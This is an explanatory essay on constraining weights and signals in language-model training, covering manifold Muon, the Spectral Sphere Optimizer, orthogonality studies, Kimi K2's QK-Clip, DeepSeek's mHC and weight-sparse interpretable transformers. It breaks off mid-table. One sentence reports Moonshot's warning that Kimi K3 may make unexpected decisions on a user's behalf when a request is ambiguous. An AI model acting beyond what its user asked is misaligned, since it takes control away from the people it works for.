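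Developers routinely normalise activations, and Muon in effect normalises updates, but few developers normalise the weights themselves. The essay gives several reasons to do so. An update of norm 0.01 changes a matrix of norm 1 by one per cent but a matrix of norm 5 by only 0.2 per cent, so learning slows as the matrix grows. If the norm is fixed, developers know the relative size of every update in advance, the weights cannot explode, and developers can focus their tuning on the quantities whose size matters most. The constraint can also keep the condition number small, which is the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. A matrix with a ratio near 1 scales all directions by nearly the same factor, which makes its effect more predictable. Limiting the norms also makes Lipschitz guarantees easier to obtain.

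### A step along the surface

The simplest case is a vector w that must keep a length of 1. In two dimensions, it can move only around a circle. Let g be the gradient and η the learning rate. The optimiser first removes the part of the gradient that points along w, because that part would only change the length:

t = g − (w · g) w

It then takes a step of length η against t, and divides by the new length to return to the circle:

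w ← (w − η t / |t|) / √(1 + η²)

Suppose w is (0.6, 0.8), g is (1, 2) and η is 0.1. Then w · g is 2.2, and t is (1, 2) − (1.32, 1.76), or (−0.32, 0.24), which has length 0.4. The step moves w to (0.68, 0.74), which has length 1.005. Dividing by this length, an operation called a retraction, gives (0.677, 0.736). The retraction shortens the vector by only half a per cent, so w moves by almost exactly the learning rate.

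An ordinary step of length 0.1 straight against the gradient, followed by rescaling, would have moved w by only about 0.02, because most of the step would have shortened w and the rescaling would have undone that.

### The four steps of manifold Muon

For a matrix W with at least as many rows as columns, all singular values equal one exactly when WᵀW is the identity matrix. The matrices that meet this condition form the Stiefel manifold. To a first approximation, a small change A keeps W on the manifold if AᵀW + WᵀA = 0. An ordinary Muon step usually violates this condition, so Manifold Muon corrects the gradient matrix G before computing the update. In the formulas below, msign sets all singular values of a matrix to one.

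1. Find a matrix Λ for which the update in the next step satisfies the condition, using a series of small adjustments.
2. Compute the update A = −η · msign(G + 2W(Λ + Λᵀ)).
3. Add A to W.
4. Replace W with msign(W), which removes the small remaining error.

To a first approximation, this change reduces the loss fastest among all those that satisfy the condition and have a spectral norm of at most η. For example, let W be the two-by-two identity matrix and let G have rows (1, 3) and (1, 2). The correction cancels the symmetric part of G and leaves the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which msign does not change. With η = 0.1, the third step gives a matrix with rows (1, −0.1) and (0.1, 1). Its singular values are both 1.005, and the fourth step returns them to 1, which gives a rotation by 5.7 degrees. If training starts from the identity and takes small steps, it can only rotate this matrix, so it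 controls one angle instead of four separate numbers.

### How far one training step can move the output

The essay builds on the modular norm, which turns limits on individual layers into a limit for the whole network. For example, suppose two layers have weight matrices whose singular values are all one. If training changes these matrices by δ₁ and δ₂ in spectral norm, the output for an input of length 1 moves by at most δ₁ + δ₂, because the second layer cannot magnify the change in the first layer's output.

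The modular norm divides a total learning rate among the layers. It measures their joint change by the larger of s₁δ₁ and s₂δ₂, where s₁ and s₂ are coefficients chosen for the network. With both set to 2, the norm is at least δ₁ + δ₂. An optimiser that limits it to 0.1 allows each layer a step of 0.05, and the output moves by at most 0.1. If the second matrix had a spectral norm of 3, it could triple any change in the first layer's output, so s₁ would have to be 6, reducing the first layer's step to about 0.017.

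Constraining the weights keeps these coefficients small. In a chain of 24 matrices with singular values of one, a change of 0.01 to the first matrix moves the final output by at most 0.01. In the earlier example, where the later matrices had a norm of 2, the bound was about 84,000. But the bound applies only to a single training step. Two outputs of length 1 are at most 2 apart, and 20 steps of up to 0.1 each can move the output that far. The bound helps developers choose learning rates, but it doesn't usefully limit how much a whole training run can change the model's output.

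Thinking Machines reported only one experiment, in which a small network trained on CIFAR-10 for less than a minute. Manifold Muon reached higher accuracy than AdamW on both training and test images, and the singular values stayed close to one, but each step took longer. Since the comparison was with AdamW, the improvement could have come from either the constraint or Muon's way of choosing updates. Bernstein called the test a sanity check and acknowledged that hard constraints like this may not be the right choice.

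### Fixing only the largest singular value

Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, considered the Stiefel constraint too rigid. Their Spectral Sphere Optimizer fixes the largest singular value of each matrix and lets the others take any smaller value. The required value is

R = c · √(outputs / inputs)

where c is a constant that the developer chooses. With c = 1, a matrix that turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096 must have a spectral norm of 2. The output vector has four times as many entries, so it has to be twice as long for its entries to keep the same typical size. This rule comes from the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, a set of scaling rules that let developers tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a wider one. μP requires both the weights and their updates to follow the rule. Muon controls only the updates, and Xie and colleagues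 therefore describe it as half-aligned with μP.

Each step resembles a step of manifold Muon but is simpler, because the optimiser has to find only a single number, instead of the matrix Λ, to keep the largest singular value constant. It finds this number by bisection, then rescales the matrix to remove the remaining error. The search made each training step 11 per cent slower than with Muon. A simpler version, MuonSphere, skips the search and only rescales, which made each step 1 per cent slower.

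When training a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, Muon reached AdamW's final loss in 12 per cent fewer steps, and the Spectral Sphere Optimizer did so in 19 per cent fewer. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 54.8 per cent with AdamW, 55.3 with Muon, 56.2 with MuonSphere and 56.4 with the Spectral Sphere Optimizer. Most of the Spectral Sphere Optimizer's accuracy gain over Muon therefore came from the rescaling in MuonSphere. The comparison used a weight decay of 0.1 for Muon and a learning rate tuned for AdamW, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

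Xie and colleagues also trained a model with eight billion weights in which a router sends each token to a few of 64 specialised blocks, called experts. The constraint gave the lowest loss and spread the tokens most evenly across the experts. In a narrow model with 200 layers, the loss jumped repeatedly with AdamW, while the constrained model trained most stably and reached the lowest loss.

Under the constraint, the activations of the 1.7-billion-weight model stayed at a constant size. With Muon they drifted slightly, and with AdamW some measures of their size reached about 100 times their values with the other optimisers. Muon therefore avoided most of this increase without fixing the weights' norms. Even with the constraint, the residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output, remained the main source of extreme values.

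The claim that constraints simplify tuning had better support. Across models from 70 million to 1.8 billion weights, the best learning rate stayed about the same with the Spectral Sphere Optimizer but shifted with Muon. The developer still has to choose c, and 2 worked best. With c = 2, the product bound for 24 matrices is again about 17 million, even after allowing for their shapes.

### Controlling the updates instead of the weights

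Zhao (2026) argues in *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* that for moderately large models, the optimiser can keep the spectral norm constant through its updates alone, without rescaling the weights. Before applying msign, it removes the part of the gradient that would affect the direction the matrix stretches most. For example, if a matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 0.2, an update that leaves the first coordinate alone can add up to 0.8 to the second factor, and the spectral norm stays at 1.

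In general, the update must be smaller than the gap between the two largest singular values. Zhao considers this realistic for vectors of up to about 4,096 entries. In a random matrix the gap shrinks towards zero as the matrix grows, so very wide models would still need rescaling. Another drawback is that, while the condition holds, updates cannot change the direction that the matrix stretches most, so it stays as it was at random initialization.

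This still constrains the weights, even though the program enforces the constraint through the updates. Ordinary Muon with weight decay similarly limits the norm, but only to 1/λ, which is usually much higher than the value μP requires. Zhao offers a mathematical argument but does not establish how well a language model would learn under such updates.

### Orthogonal rows in language models

Bernstein had proposed making all singular values equal, which neither of these methods does. Kirato Yoshihara (2026) tried equal singular values in *Different Layers, Different Manifolds*, using GPT-2 models with up to 124 million weights. The loss was 3.386 without constraints and 3.368 with the Stiefel constraint on every matrix. It fell to 3.354 when the attention matrices had the Stiefel constraint and the MLP matrices had a looser one that keeps their rows at right angles but lets the row lengths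 vary.

*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. It compares 14 ways of training matrices with orthogonal rows, using models with 360 million, 1.3 billion and 3.1 billion weights trained on up to 198 billion tokens.

The Stiefel constraint requires the rows of a matrix to have length 1 and be at right angles to one another (if there are more rows than columns, it applies to the columns instead). For a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, this removes 524,800 of about 1.05 million degrees of freedom. To find out which part of the constraint mattered, Hu and colleagues divided the rows of each matrix into blocks of d rows and required right angles only within a block. They also let training change the length of each row freely, so increasing d only adds right angles.

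At d = 1, the directions need not be at right angles. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) becomes the directions (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), each paired with a length of 2.24. The optimiser moves each direction along a sphere, adjusts its length separately, and can produce any matrix without a row of zeros. At d = 2, the two directions would have to be at right angles, so no choice of lengths would produce this matrix.

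The comparison also included MuonH, which keeps each matrix's sum of squared weights constant. The table gives the loss on held-out text after training on 40 tokens per weight. Almost every figure is an average over three runs with different random seeds.

| Method | 360 million weights | 1.3 billion | 3.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2.475 | 2.197 | 2.036 |
| MuonH | 2.469 | 2.191 | 2.031 |
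| Row spheres (d = 1) | 2.462 | 2.184 | 2.024 |
| Blocks of 8 rows | 2.463 | – | – |
| Blocks of 32 rows | 2.467 | 2.186 | 2.025 |
| Blocks of 128 rows | 2.481 | 2.192 | – |
| Blocks of 256 rows | 2.499 | 2.199 | – |
| Blocks of 1,024 rows | 2.617 | 2.241 | – |
| Manifold Muon, blocks of 1,024 rows | 2.604 | 2.247 | – |

In the largest model, the row spheres reached a loss 0.012 lower than Muon's, which means the model gave the correct token about 1.2 per cent more probability. Blocks of 8 rows made no clear difference. Blocks of 32 rows did worse in every run of the smallest model, but about 5 per cent more training would close the gap, and the gap was smaller in larger models. With blocks of 1,024 rows, the smallest model gave the correct token about 14 per cent less probability than with row spheres.

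Manifold Muon did worse than row spheres at every block size and model size that Hu and colleagues tried, so the quicker approximation they used in the other runs is unlikely to have caused the poor results.

They also tried multiplying each block by a learned matrix so that its rows could again point in similar directions. In blocks of 32 rows, this removed the penalty but gave no consistent advantage over row spheres. It helped only on the query and key matrices of attention, in blocks of 64 rows, where it lowered the loss by 0.0046 in the smallest model but by only 0.0007 in the largest. With blocks of 128 rows, a few query-key scores in the largest model rose to between 300 and 5,000, compared with at most 222 for row spheres, because nothing limits how much the learned matrix can stretch a vector.

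These results are evidence against the idea that a small condition number improves training. In the smallest model, blocks of 32 rows had a typical condition number of 1.30 with the right-angle constraint and 1.54 without it, yet the constrained model had the higher loss. The constraint also didn't make whole matrices well conditioned, since the full query and key matrices still had a typical condition number of about 7,000.

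Larger blocks made training more stable in one case. Hu and colleagues trained image generators without normalising the queries and keys, and some runs with AdamW or row spheres failed late in training. Runs with larger blocks that had a single learned length per block never failed, because this constraint limited the product of the query and key matrices. But when they normalised the queries and keys, which limits the activations rather than the weights, none of 41 runs failed, and the images were better than those from the larger blocks without normalisation.

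### Five earlier results, tested again

Hu and colleagues re-examined five methods because other researchers had reported benefits from orthogonality. Two of the methods, POET and Pion, train a language model by rotating its weight matrices, which leaves their singular values unchanged. The released code for both stored the competing AdamW model and the optimiser's running averages in a 16-bit format. With 32-bit storage, POET's advantage in a short run fell from 0.031 to 0.009. In a separate series of runs, POET was 0.37 ahead of AdamW after 0.6 billion tokens but 0.019 behind after 30 billion. Pion's published advantage was 0.035, but in a new run with longer passages of text, Pion was 0.015 behind 16-bit AdamW and 0.095 behind 32-bit AdamW.

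Two other methods apply to fine-tuning. StelLA puts the Stiefel constraint on the factors of a low-rank adapter. In a Llama model with eight billion weights, unconstrained factors gave an accuracy of 84.5 per cent on common-sense questions. Fixing only the lengths of the factors' columns raised this to 86.7 per cent, and also keeping the columns at right angles to each other gave 86.6 per cent. PSOFT learns a rotation of part of each weight matrix. Replacing the rotation with a matrix whose rows merely have length 1 did not reduce accuracy, although the better version depended on the learning rate.

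The fifth was Yoshihara's use of different constraints for attention and MLP matrices. In the 360-million-weight model, applying the looser constraint to the MLP matrices raised the loss by 0.013, and constraining the attention matrices in blocks of 32 orthogonal rows raised it by 0.003. This is weaker evidence than a repetition of the original experiment would be, because the models were larger and the constraints covered blocks of rows instead of whole matrices.

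The evidence from the five cases is uneven. The POET and Pion runs used one random seed each, and neither method requires orthogonal rows, so these runs mainly show how much a poorly configured baseline can distort a comparison. StelLA provides the most direct support because Hu and colleagues added the fixed lengths and the right angles separately, in four runs each. They did not test penalties that only encourage orthogonality.

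### Is it the constraint or the learning rate?

Row spheres may help by controlling the effective learning rate, which has little to do with limiting the weights. If the norm of a matrix doubles while its updates stay the same size, each update turns the matrix only half as far, which has much the same effect as halving the learning rate. With weight decay, the norm changes throughout training, and the effective learning rate changes with it. Fixing the norm makes the effective learning rate follow the developer's schedule. According to Hu and colleagues, Yu and colleagues (2026) and Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the advantage of fixed-norm training to this effect. If this explanation is right, a better learning-rate schedule could achieve much of the same gain without the constraint.

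Hu and colleagues accept that the effective learning rate may explain part of their result. In the smallest model, row spheres reduced the loss by 0.0131 compared with Muon. Fixing every row's length at 1 accounted for 0.0072 of this reduction, and letting training adjust the lengths accounted for the other 0.0059. The effective learning rate could explain the first part but not easily the second, since the adjustable lengths are a change to the model's parameters. It also cannot explain why the right-angle constraint did not do better, because the effective learning rate of the directions was the same at every block size.

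A further experiment suggests that how the optimiser updates the weights matters more than which values they can take. Hu and colleagues let Muon update ordinary weights and normalised the rows only when the network used them. This model could represent the same matrices as one whose rows were constrained to spheres, but it achieved only 0.0055 of the improvement.

Controlling the size of the weights is the part of Bernstein's proposal that has held up. Fixing norms, or training the length and direction of each row separately, gives slightly better language models and makes the learning rate easier to interpret. Requiring large blocks of rows to be at right angles made the models worse. But the best-performing version puts no limit on the weights, because the row lengths can grow freely. Even if every row has length 1, a matrix with 1,024 rows can have a spectral norm of up to 32, and the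 product bound for 24 such matrices is about 10^36.

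## Constraints used to stabilise very large training runs

When a very large training run fails, the developer loses weeks of work on expensive hardware. Two Chinese companies have built constraints into models with more than a trillion weights, mainly to prevent such failures. Moonshot AI limits the scores that attention computes, and DeepSeek limits the small matrices that mix activations between layers.

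### How attention scores explode

Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has 1.04 trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot chose the Muon optimizer because, in earlier tests, models trained with it had learned more from the same amount of text than models trained with AdamW. But attention scores grew out of control more often with Muon, according to the technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025).

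Softmax turns attention scores, which are the scaled dot products of queries and keys, into shares of attention. The ratio between two shares depends on the difference between their scores. If two tokens score 10 and 9.9, the first receives about 1.1 times the share of the second. Multiplying both scores by 100, to 1,000 and 990, raises that ratio to about 22,000. Attention then goes almost entirely to one token, and a small change in the weights can switch it to another.

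The dot product of a query and a key can't exceed

|x| · |y| · ‖Wq‖ · ‖Wk‖

where x and y are the activation vectors of the two tokens, and the last two factors are the spectral norms of the query and key matrices. Normalisation layers keep x and y at a steady size, so runaway growth must come from the matrices. If both norms double, the score can quadruple. Weight decay does cap these norms under Muon, but too loosely to help. At the cap of 128 calculated earlier for a matrix 4,096 wide, the two norms together could multiply the score by 16,384.

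Moonshot hypothesises that the optimisers differ because of the shape of their updates. A Muon update has equal singular values in all directions, so some part of it is likely to line up with a direction that the matrix already stretches strongly, and the two stretches add. AdamW's updates concentrate on a few directions and are less likely to line up in this way. In Moonlight, an earlier model with 16 billion weights, the singular values were spread more evenly after training with Muon than with AdamW. This fits the hypothesis but does not test whether such alignment makes the scores explode.

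When Moonshot trained a model with 53 billion weights using ordinary Muon, the largest attention score soon passed 1,000. Scores that large usually led to jumps in the loss and occasionally made training fail.

### The QK-Clip rule

Other developers had squashed any scores that were too large. Moonshot considered this insufficient because the dot products used to compute them can keep growing. Another common method normalises the queries and keys. Kimi K2, however, uses a memory-saving form of attention called multi-head latent attention. Moonshot says normalisation does not work with it because it never computes the full keys when the model is in use. Moonshot therefore shrank the weights, with a rule called QK-Clip.

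Attention runs in parallel units called heads, each with its own query and key matrices. During each training step, the program records the largest score S that each head produces on the current batch of text. If S exceeds a threshold τ, which was 100 for Kimi K2, the program calculates

γ = τ / S

and multiplies the head's query and key matrices by √γ after the optimiser has updated them.

Suppose the largest score is 121. Then γ is 100/121 and √γ is 10/11. The query and the key each shrink to 10/11 of their length, so the same pair now scores 100. A pair in the same head that scored 60.5 now scores 50. The spectral norms of both matrices also fall by about 9 per cent. Heads that stayed below the threshold don't change.

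In latent attention, all heads share the part of each key that encodes a token's position, so shrinking it for one head would affect the rest. The program leaves this part unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query by γ instead of √γ, which lowers the score by the same proportion.

QK-Clip checks scores only on the current batch, so a different passage or the next update could still produce a score above 100. It also sets no fixed limit on the norm of the query or key matrix. A head's matrices can have large norms and still produce low scores if its queries and keys happen to align poorly. Attention with QK-Clip therefore has no Lipschitz bound that holds for every input.

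### The record over a full run

About 500 of Kimi K2's 3,904 attention heads (12.7 per cent) needed at least one correction in the first 70,000 training steps, and none needed one afterwards. The largest attention score rose quickly to 100 and stayed there, then fell to a stable level on its own after about 30 per cent of the run. The loss showed no sudden jumps over 15.5 trillion tokens, although Moonshot's graph leaves out the very beginning of training.

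Clipping did not seem to make the model worse. Moonshot trained two models with three billion weights each, one with ordinary Muon and one with QK-Clip at a much stricter threshold of 30. Their losses were nearly identical, and their benchmark results did not differ significantly.

The evidence of what happens without clipping comes from the 53-billion-weight model, so it is less certain that Kimi K2 itself would have failed. A high score is not always a sign of trouble. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model already in use. Between 26 and 28 of its heads exceeded Moonshot's threshold of 100. During fine-tuning, the largest score stayed within 1 per cent of its starting value with both AdamW and Muon, so clipping was unnecessary. The danger seems to come from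 scores that keep growing during training, and the threshold of 100 is a practical choice.

Limiting the query and key matrices does not prevent every kind of failure. *Musec* (2026) compared optimisers on small language models at increasing learning rates. At the highest rate, ordinary Muon failed on all three models, while Muon with QK-Clip failed on two and reached a much higher loss on the third. A method that instead limits the singular values of Muon's running average of gradients remained stable.

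The developers of at least one later model also used QK-Clip. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a threshold of 100 for most of pretraining and 200 for a later stage with passages of up to 256,000 tokens. The developers checked the scores only every ten steps to save computation.

It is less clear whether Moonshot kept QK-Clip. *Kimi K3* (2026), the company's announcement of a model with 2.8 trillion weights, does not mention it, but does mention Per-Head Muon, which updates each attention head separately. This may address a cause of growing attention scores that *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) identifies. In a model with seven billion weights, the scores kept growing under Muon even though the developers normalised the queries and keys, because they normalised all the heads in a layer together and a few heads could still dominate. Normalising each head separately stopped the growth.

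### Several residual streams instead of one

DeepSeek's constraint concerns the residual connection, which adds each block's output to a running total. Zhu and colleagues proposed hyper-connections in 2024 as a richer version. The network keeps several running totals, called streams, in parallel. DeepSeek uses four. At each layer, the network combines the streams into one input for the block, distributes the block's output among the streams, and mixes the streams with one another:

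X_new = H · X + w · block(r · X)

X contains the streams, one per row. The numbers in r determine how much of each stream the block reads, and those in w determine how much of its output goes to each stream. H is the mixing matrix, which has only 16 entries when there are four streams. The network calculates r, w and H for each token from the current activations. This takes little arithmetic, because the block still processes a single vector of the usual width.

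The trouble comes from multiplying many mixing matrices together. Suppose there are two streams and H has rows (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), so each stream adds a tenth of the other to itself. If both streams start at 1, they reach 1.1 after one layer and about 3,000 after 84. With −0.1 in place of 0.1, they would shrink to about 0.00014 after 84 layers. An ordinary residual connection avoids both outcomes because it passes the running total on unchanged.

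In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found this effect in a DeepSeek model with 27 billion weights. They multiplied the mixing matrices of successive layers and added up the absolute values in each row and each column of the product. The largest row sum is the maximum factor by which the product can enlarge the biggest value in any stream. The largest column sum gives the same limit for the gradients, which travel backwards through the network. These limits peaked at about 3,000. Around step 12,000, the loss rose sharply and the gradients became unstable.

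### Why averaging cannot amplify

DeepSeek's solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires every mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to 1. For example, the matrix with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) turns streams with values 10 and 2 into 7.6 and 4.4.

Each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The total also stays the same, at 12 in this example, because the columns sum to 1. The overall length can't grow either, because the square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares. Adding these averages over all the new streams gives each old square a total weight of 1, so the sum of squares can't increase and the spectral norm is at most 1.

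Both conditions matter, because a matrix whose rows sum to 1 can still lengthen its input. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), for example, copies the first stream into both places, turning (1, 0) into (1, 1), which is 1.41 times as long.

The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the limit of 1 holds however many layers the network has.

### A Sinkhorn-Knopp projection by hand

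The network first produces unrestricted numbers and takes the exponential of each, which makes them positive. The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm then divides each column by its sum, divides each row by its sum, and repeats both steps. Suppose the exponentials form the matrix with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1), whose spectral norm is about 4.3. Its columns sum to 5 and 2, and dividing by these sums gives rows of (0.8, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.5). These rows sum to 1.3 and 0.7, and dividing by these sums gives rows of (0.615, 0.385) and (0.286, 0.714). The table shows the later steps.

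| Passes | First row | Second row | Column sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 2 |
| 1 | 0.615, 0.385 | 0.286, 0.714 | 0.901, 1.099 |
| 2 | 0.661, 0.339 | 0.328, 0.672 | 0.989, 1.011 |
| 3 | 0.666, 0.334 | 0.333, 0.667 | 0.999, 1.001 |
| Limit | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1, 1 |

In this example the error shrinks about ninefold with each pass. DeepSeek runs 20 passes for each mixing matrix.

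### Results at 27 billion weights

With the constraint, the largest gain over many layers fell from nearly 3,000 to about 1.6. It did not reach 1 because 20 passes only approximate the limit. The surge in the loss disappeared, and the gradients stayed about as steady as in a model with ordinary residual connections. The final loss was 0.021 lower than in that model. Xie, Wei and colleagues also compared all three versions on eight benchmarks, with scores in per cent.

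| Benchmark | Ordinary residual | Free mixing | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
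| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |
| Average | 53.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 |

Most of the improvement came from having several streams. Mixing them freely raised the average by 3.6 points despite the instability, and constraining the mixing added another 0.9. The advantage in loss over the ordinary model shrank only slightly as models grew from 3 billion to 27 billion weights.

With four streams, mHC added 6.7 per cent to the training time. Most of the extra time comes from moving four times as much data in and out of memory at every layer, and DeepSeek had to write specialised software to keep the increase this small.

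DeepSeek then adopted the method in its main models. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company used mHC in both V4-Pro, the 1.6-trillion-weight model mentioned earlier, and V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights. DeepSeek trained each on at least 32 trillion tokens.

### Errors in the projection

Wang and Qiu (2026), in *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, point out that the algorithm converges slowly on some matrices, so a fixed number of passes can leave a result that is not doubly stochastic and may have a norm above 1. Convergence can be especially slow for matrices that barely mix the streams. If the limit in the two-stream example had 0.99 on the diagonal instead of 2/3, each late pass would remove only about 4 per cent of the remaining error, and 20 passes would leave almost half of it. Errors can also build up from layer to layer, and in DeepSeek's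 model they produced a measured gain of 1.6.

However, this build-up is bounded, because DeepSeek's procedure normalises the rows last. Apart from rounding, each row therefore sums to 1 even if the columns do not, and so does each row of any product of these matrices. With four streams, no column of such a product can sum to more than 4, and the product's spectral norm cannot exceed 2. Poor convergence therefore weakens the guarantee but cannot bring back gains in the thousands.

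Wang and Qiu propose replacing the repeated divisions with Newton's method. For four streams, this reduces the projection to solving for three unknowns. Their version has errors that are orders of magnitude smaller and runs more than 20 times as fast on large batches. The effect on the trained model may be modest. *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks with linear constraints* (2026) tested a more exact projection in an image classifier. It outperformed mHC even when mHC used 30 passes, but only by a small margin.

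Two other variants avoid the approximation by building matrices that are exactly doubly stochastic. Every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams. mHC-lite learns the weights of that average, but it needs 24 permutations for four streams and 40,320 for eight. KromHC needs fewer because it builds the mixing matrix from smaller doubly stochastic matrices, but it cannot produce every permitted matrix and works well only if the number of streams has small factors.

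### Does the constraint leave any mixing?

A more basic objection is that mixing streams with doubly stochastic matrices makes them more alike. In the example with streams of 10 and 2, mixing reduced the difference from 8 to 3.2. After five such layers it would be about 0.08, and the streams would be almost identical. The network can avoid this only by reordering the streams or leaving them unchanged.

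Liu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, trained a 28-layer model with 0.75 billion weights using mHC, mHC-lite and KromHC to see what networks learn under the constraint. In a typical row of a learned mixing matrix, the largest entry was between 0.90 and 1, usually on the diagonal, so each stream passed through almost unchanged. The streams also remained about as similar to one another as in a model without mixing. Liu, Zhang and Li suggest that the network stays close to its starting point, where it does not mix the streams, because more mixing would erase the differences between them.

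Liu, Zhang and Li replace the doubly stochastic matrices with matrices that can have negative entries. The row and column sums are still 1, and so is the spectral norm, which the Spectral Sphere Optimizer similarly fixes for much larger weight matrices. For three streams, one allowed matrix has rows (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). It mixes all three streams but preserves their total and their overall length, so repeated mixing does not make them more alike. Liu, Zhang and Li report better benchmark results than with the three doubly stochastic methods, and equally stable training.

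Zhang, Qin and colleagues removed the mixing instead (*On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, 2026). They trained models with 15 billion weights and averaged their scores on five benchmarks.

| Version | Mixing | Loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual | One stream | 1.678 | 52.4% |
| Original hyper-connections | Free | 1.660 | 55.8% |
| mHC without its constraint | Free | 1.657 | 56.2% |
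| mHC | Doubly stochastic | 1.659 | 55.0% |
| mHC without mixing | None | 1.660 | 55.4% |

The constrained mixing lowered the loss by only 0.001, or about 0.1 per cent more probability for the correct token, and the average score was slightly higher without it. This appears to conflict with DeepSeek's tests, in which mixing accounted for 0.022 of the total 0.027 reduction in loss. But DeepSeek tested unconstrained mixing, and added it before the learned read and write weights. Zhang and colleagues found that either unconstrained mixing or learned reading and writing could roughly match the quality of mHC, so whichever is added first will appear to account for most of the improvement.

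If the streams never mix, there is no product of mixing matrices to control. Zhang and colleagues therefore leave out mixing in their design, SimpleHC, and calculate the read and write weights for four layers at a time to reduce memory traffic. SimpleHC added 2.4 per cent to training time at the largest size they tested for speed. In their runs, mHC added between 7 and 27 per cent, and the upper end of that range is well above DeepSeek's figure. SimpleHC performed about as well as mHC in models with up to 30 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues also report that the Chinese company Tencent uses streams without mixing in a preview of its Hy4 model.

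### Steady signals and the finished model

The mHC guarantee covers only the mixing of signals already in the streams. The block at each layer adds its output to the streams, and mHC doesn't limit the weights inside the block. The mixing matrices also depend on the input, so a small change to the input can change how the streams mix. Their spectral norm of 1 therefore doesn't give a Lipschitz bound for the residual path or the whole model.

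Moonshot and DeepSeek present their constraints as ways to control the size of internal signals and prevent failures in training. Their evidence is attention scores, gains, losses and benchmark results. They do not claim that either constraint affects which requests a model refuses or whether it follows instructions. In its announcement of Kimi K3, Moonshot describes training at 2.8 trillion weights as stable, but warns that the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when a request is ambiguous. The company attributes this to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks, and advises developers who need firm limits to write them into the model's instructions.

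## Forcing most weights to zero so that a model can be understood

The constraints on very large models keep internal signals steady but do not show what those signals mean. In an ordinary language model, each neuron (one hidden value in an MLP block) connects to thousands of others and usually responds to many unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network squeezes the computations of a much larger, sparser network into too few neurons. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) therefore trained transformers at OpenAI in which almost every weight is zero, so that people might understand the remaining connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*).

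Forcing most weights to zero does not limit the size of the remaining weights, so it gives no Lipschitz bound and does not rule out any particular answer. A sparse model fits in a smaller file, which helps tighten the compression bounds on average error. Otherwise, the constraint makes behaviour more predictable only if someone inspects the connections and works out what they do.

### Training with few connections

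The models learn to predict Python code. Most have eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 entries, called channels. Training starts with all the weights in use, and each step has two parts:

1. AdamW updates every weight, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each matrix, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a matrix has rows (0.9, −0.5) and (0.3, 0.1), and half its weights may be non-zero. The program keeps the two weights largest in magnitude, 0.9 and −0.5, and sets the others to zero. If later updates change the rows to (0.8, −0.3) and (0.4, 0), it keeps 0.8 and 0.4, so the connection with weight 0.4 replaces the one with weight −0.3. The limit is a hard constraint because it holds after every step.

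The permitted share of non-zero weights falls steadily over the first half of training and then stays fixed, at about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The learning rate rises as the number of non-zero weights falls. Without this adjustment, the gradual reduction brought no benefit.

Gao and colleagues also apply the limit to the token embeddings and biases (constants added to a layer's output). They restrict the activations too, keeping only the largest quarter at various points in each layer. Each neuron keeps at least four non-zero weights, so that fewer neurons stop working. One table remains dense, and it adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the current token, so that the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

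### Finding a circuit and testing it

A circuit is a small part of the network that can perform a particular task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of some Python code. They treat each neuron, each attention channel, and each read from or write to a residual channel as a node, and each non-zero weight between two nodes as an edge.

To find a circuit, the program gives every node a number between −1 and 1 and keeps the nodes whose number is positive. Training adjusts these numbers to reduce the sum of the task error and a penalty for each node kept, while the model's weights stay fixed. A discarded node always outputs its average activation over the training data, so it carries no information about the current prompt. The goal is to find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86 per cent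 for the correct answer.

Gao and colleagues then test the circuit in two ways. They replace everything outside it with averages to see whether the circuit is sufficient for the task, and they replace only the circuit with averages to see whether it is necessary. Performance falls severely in the second test, so the rest of the model cannot take over the task.

### How the model closes a quotation mark

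In Python, a string must close with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. One sparse model produces the matching quote using 12 nodes and nine edges. The table lists the main parts.

| Part | Activation | Role |
|---|---|---|
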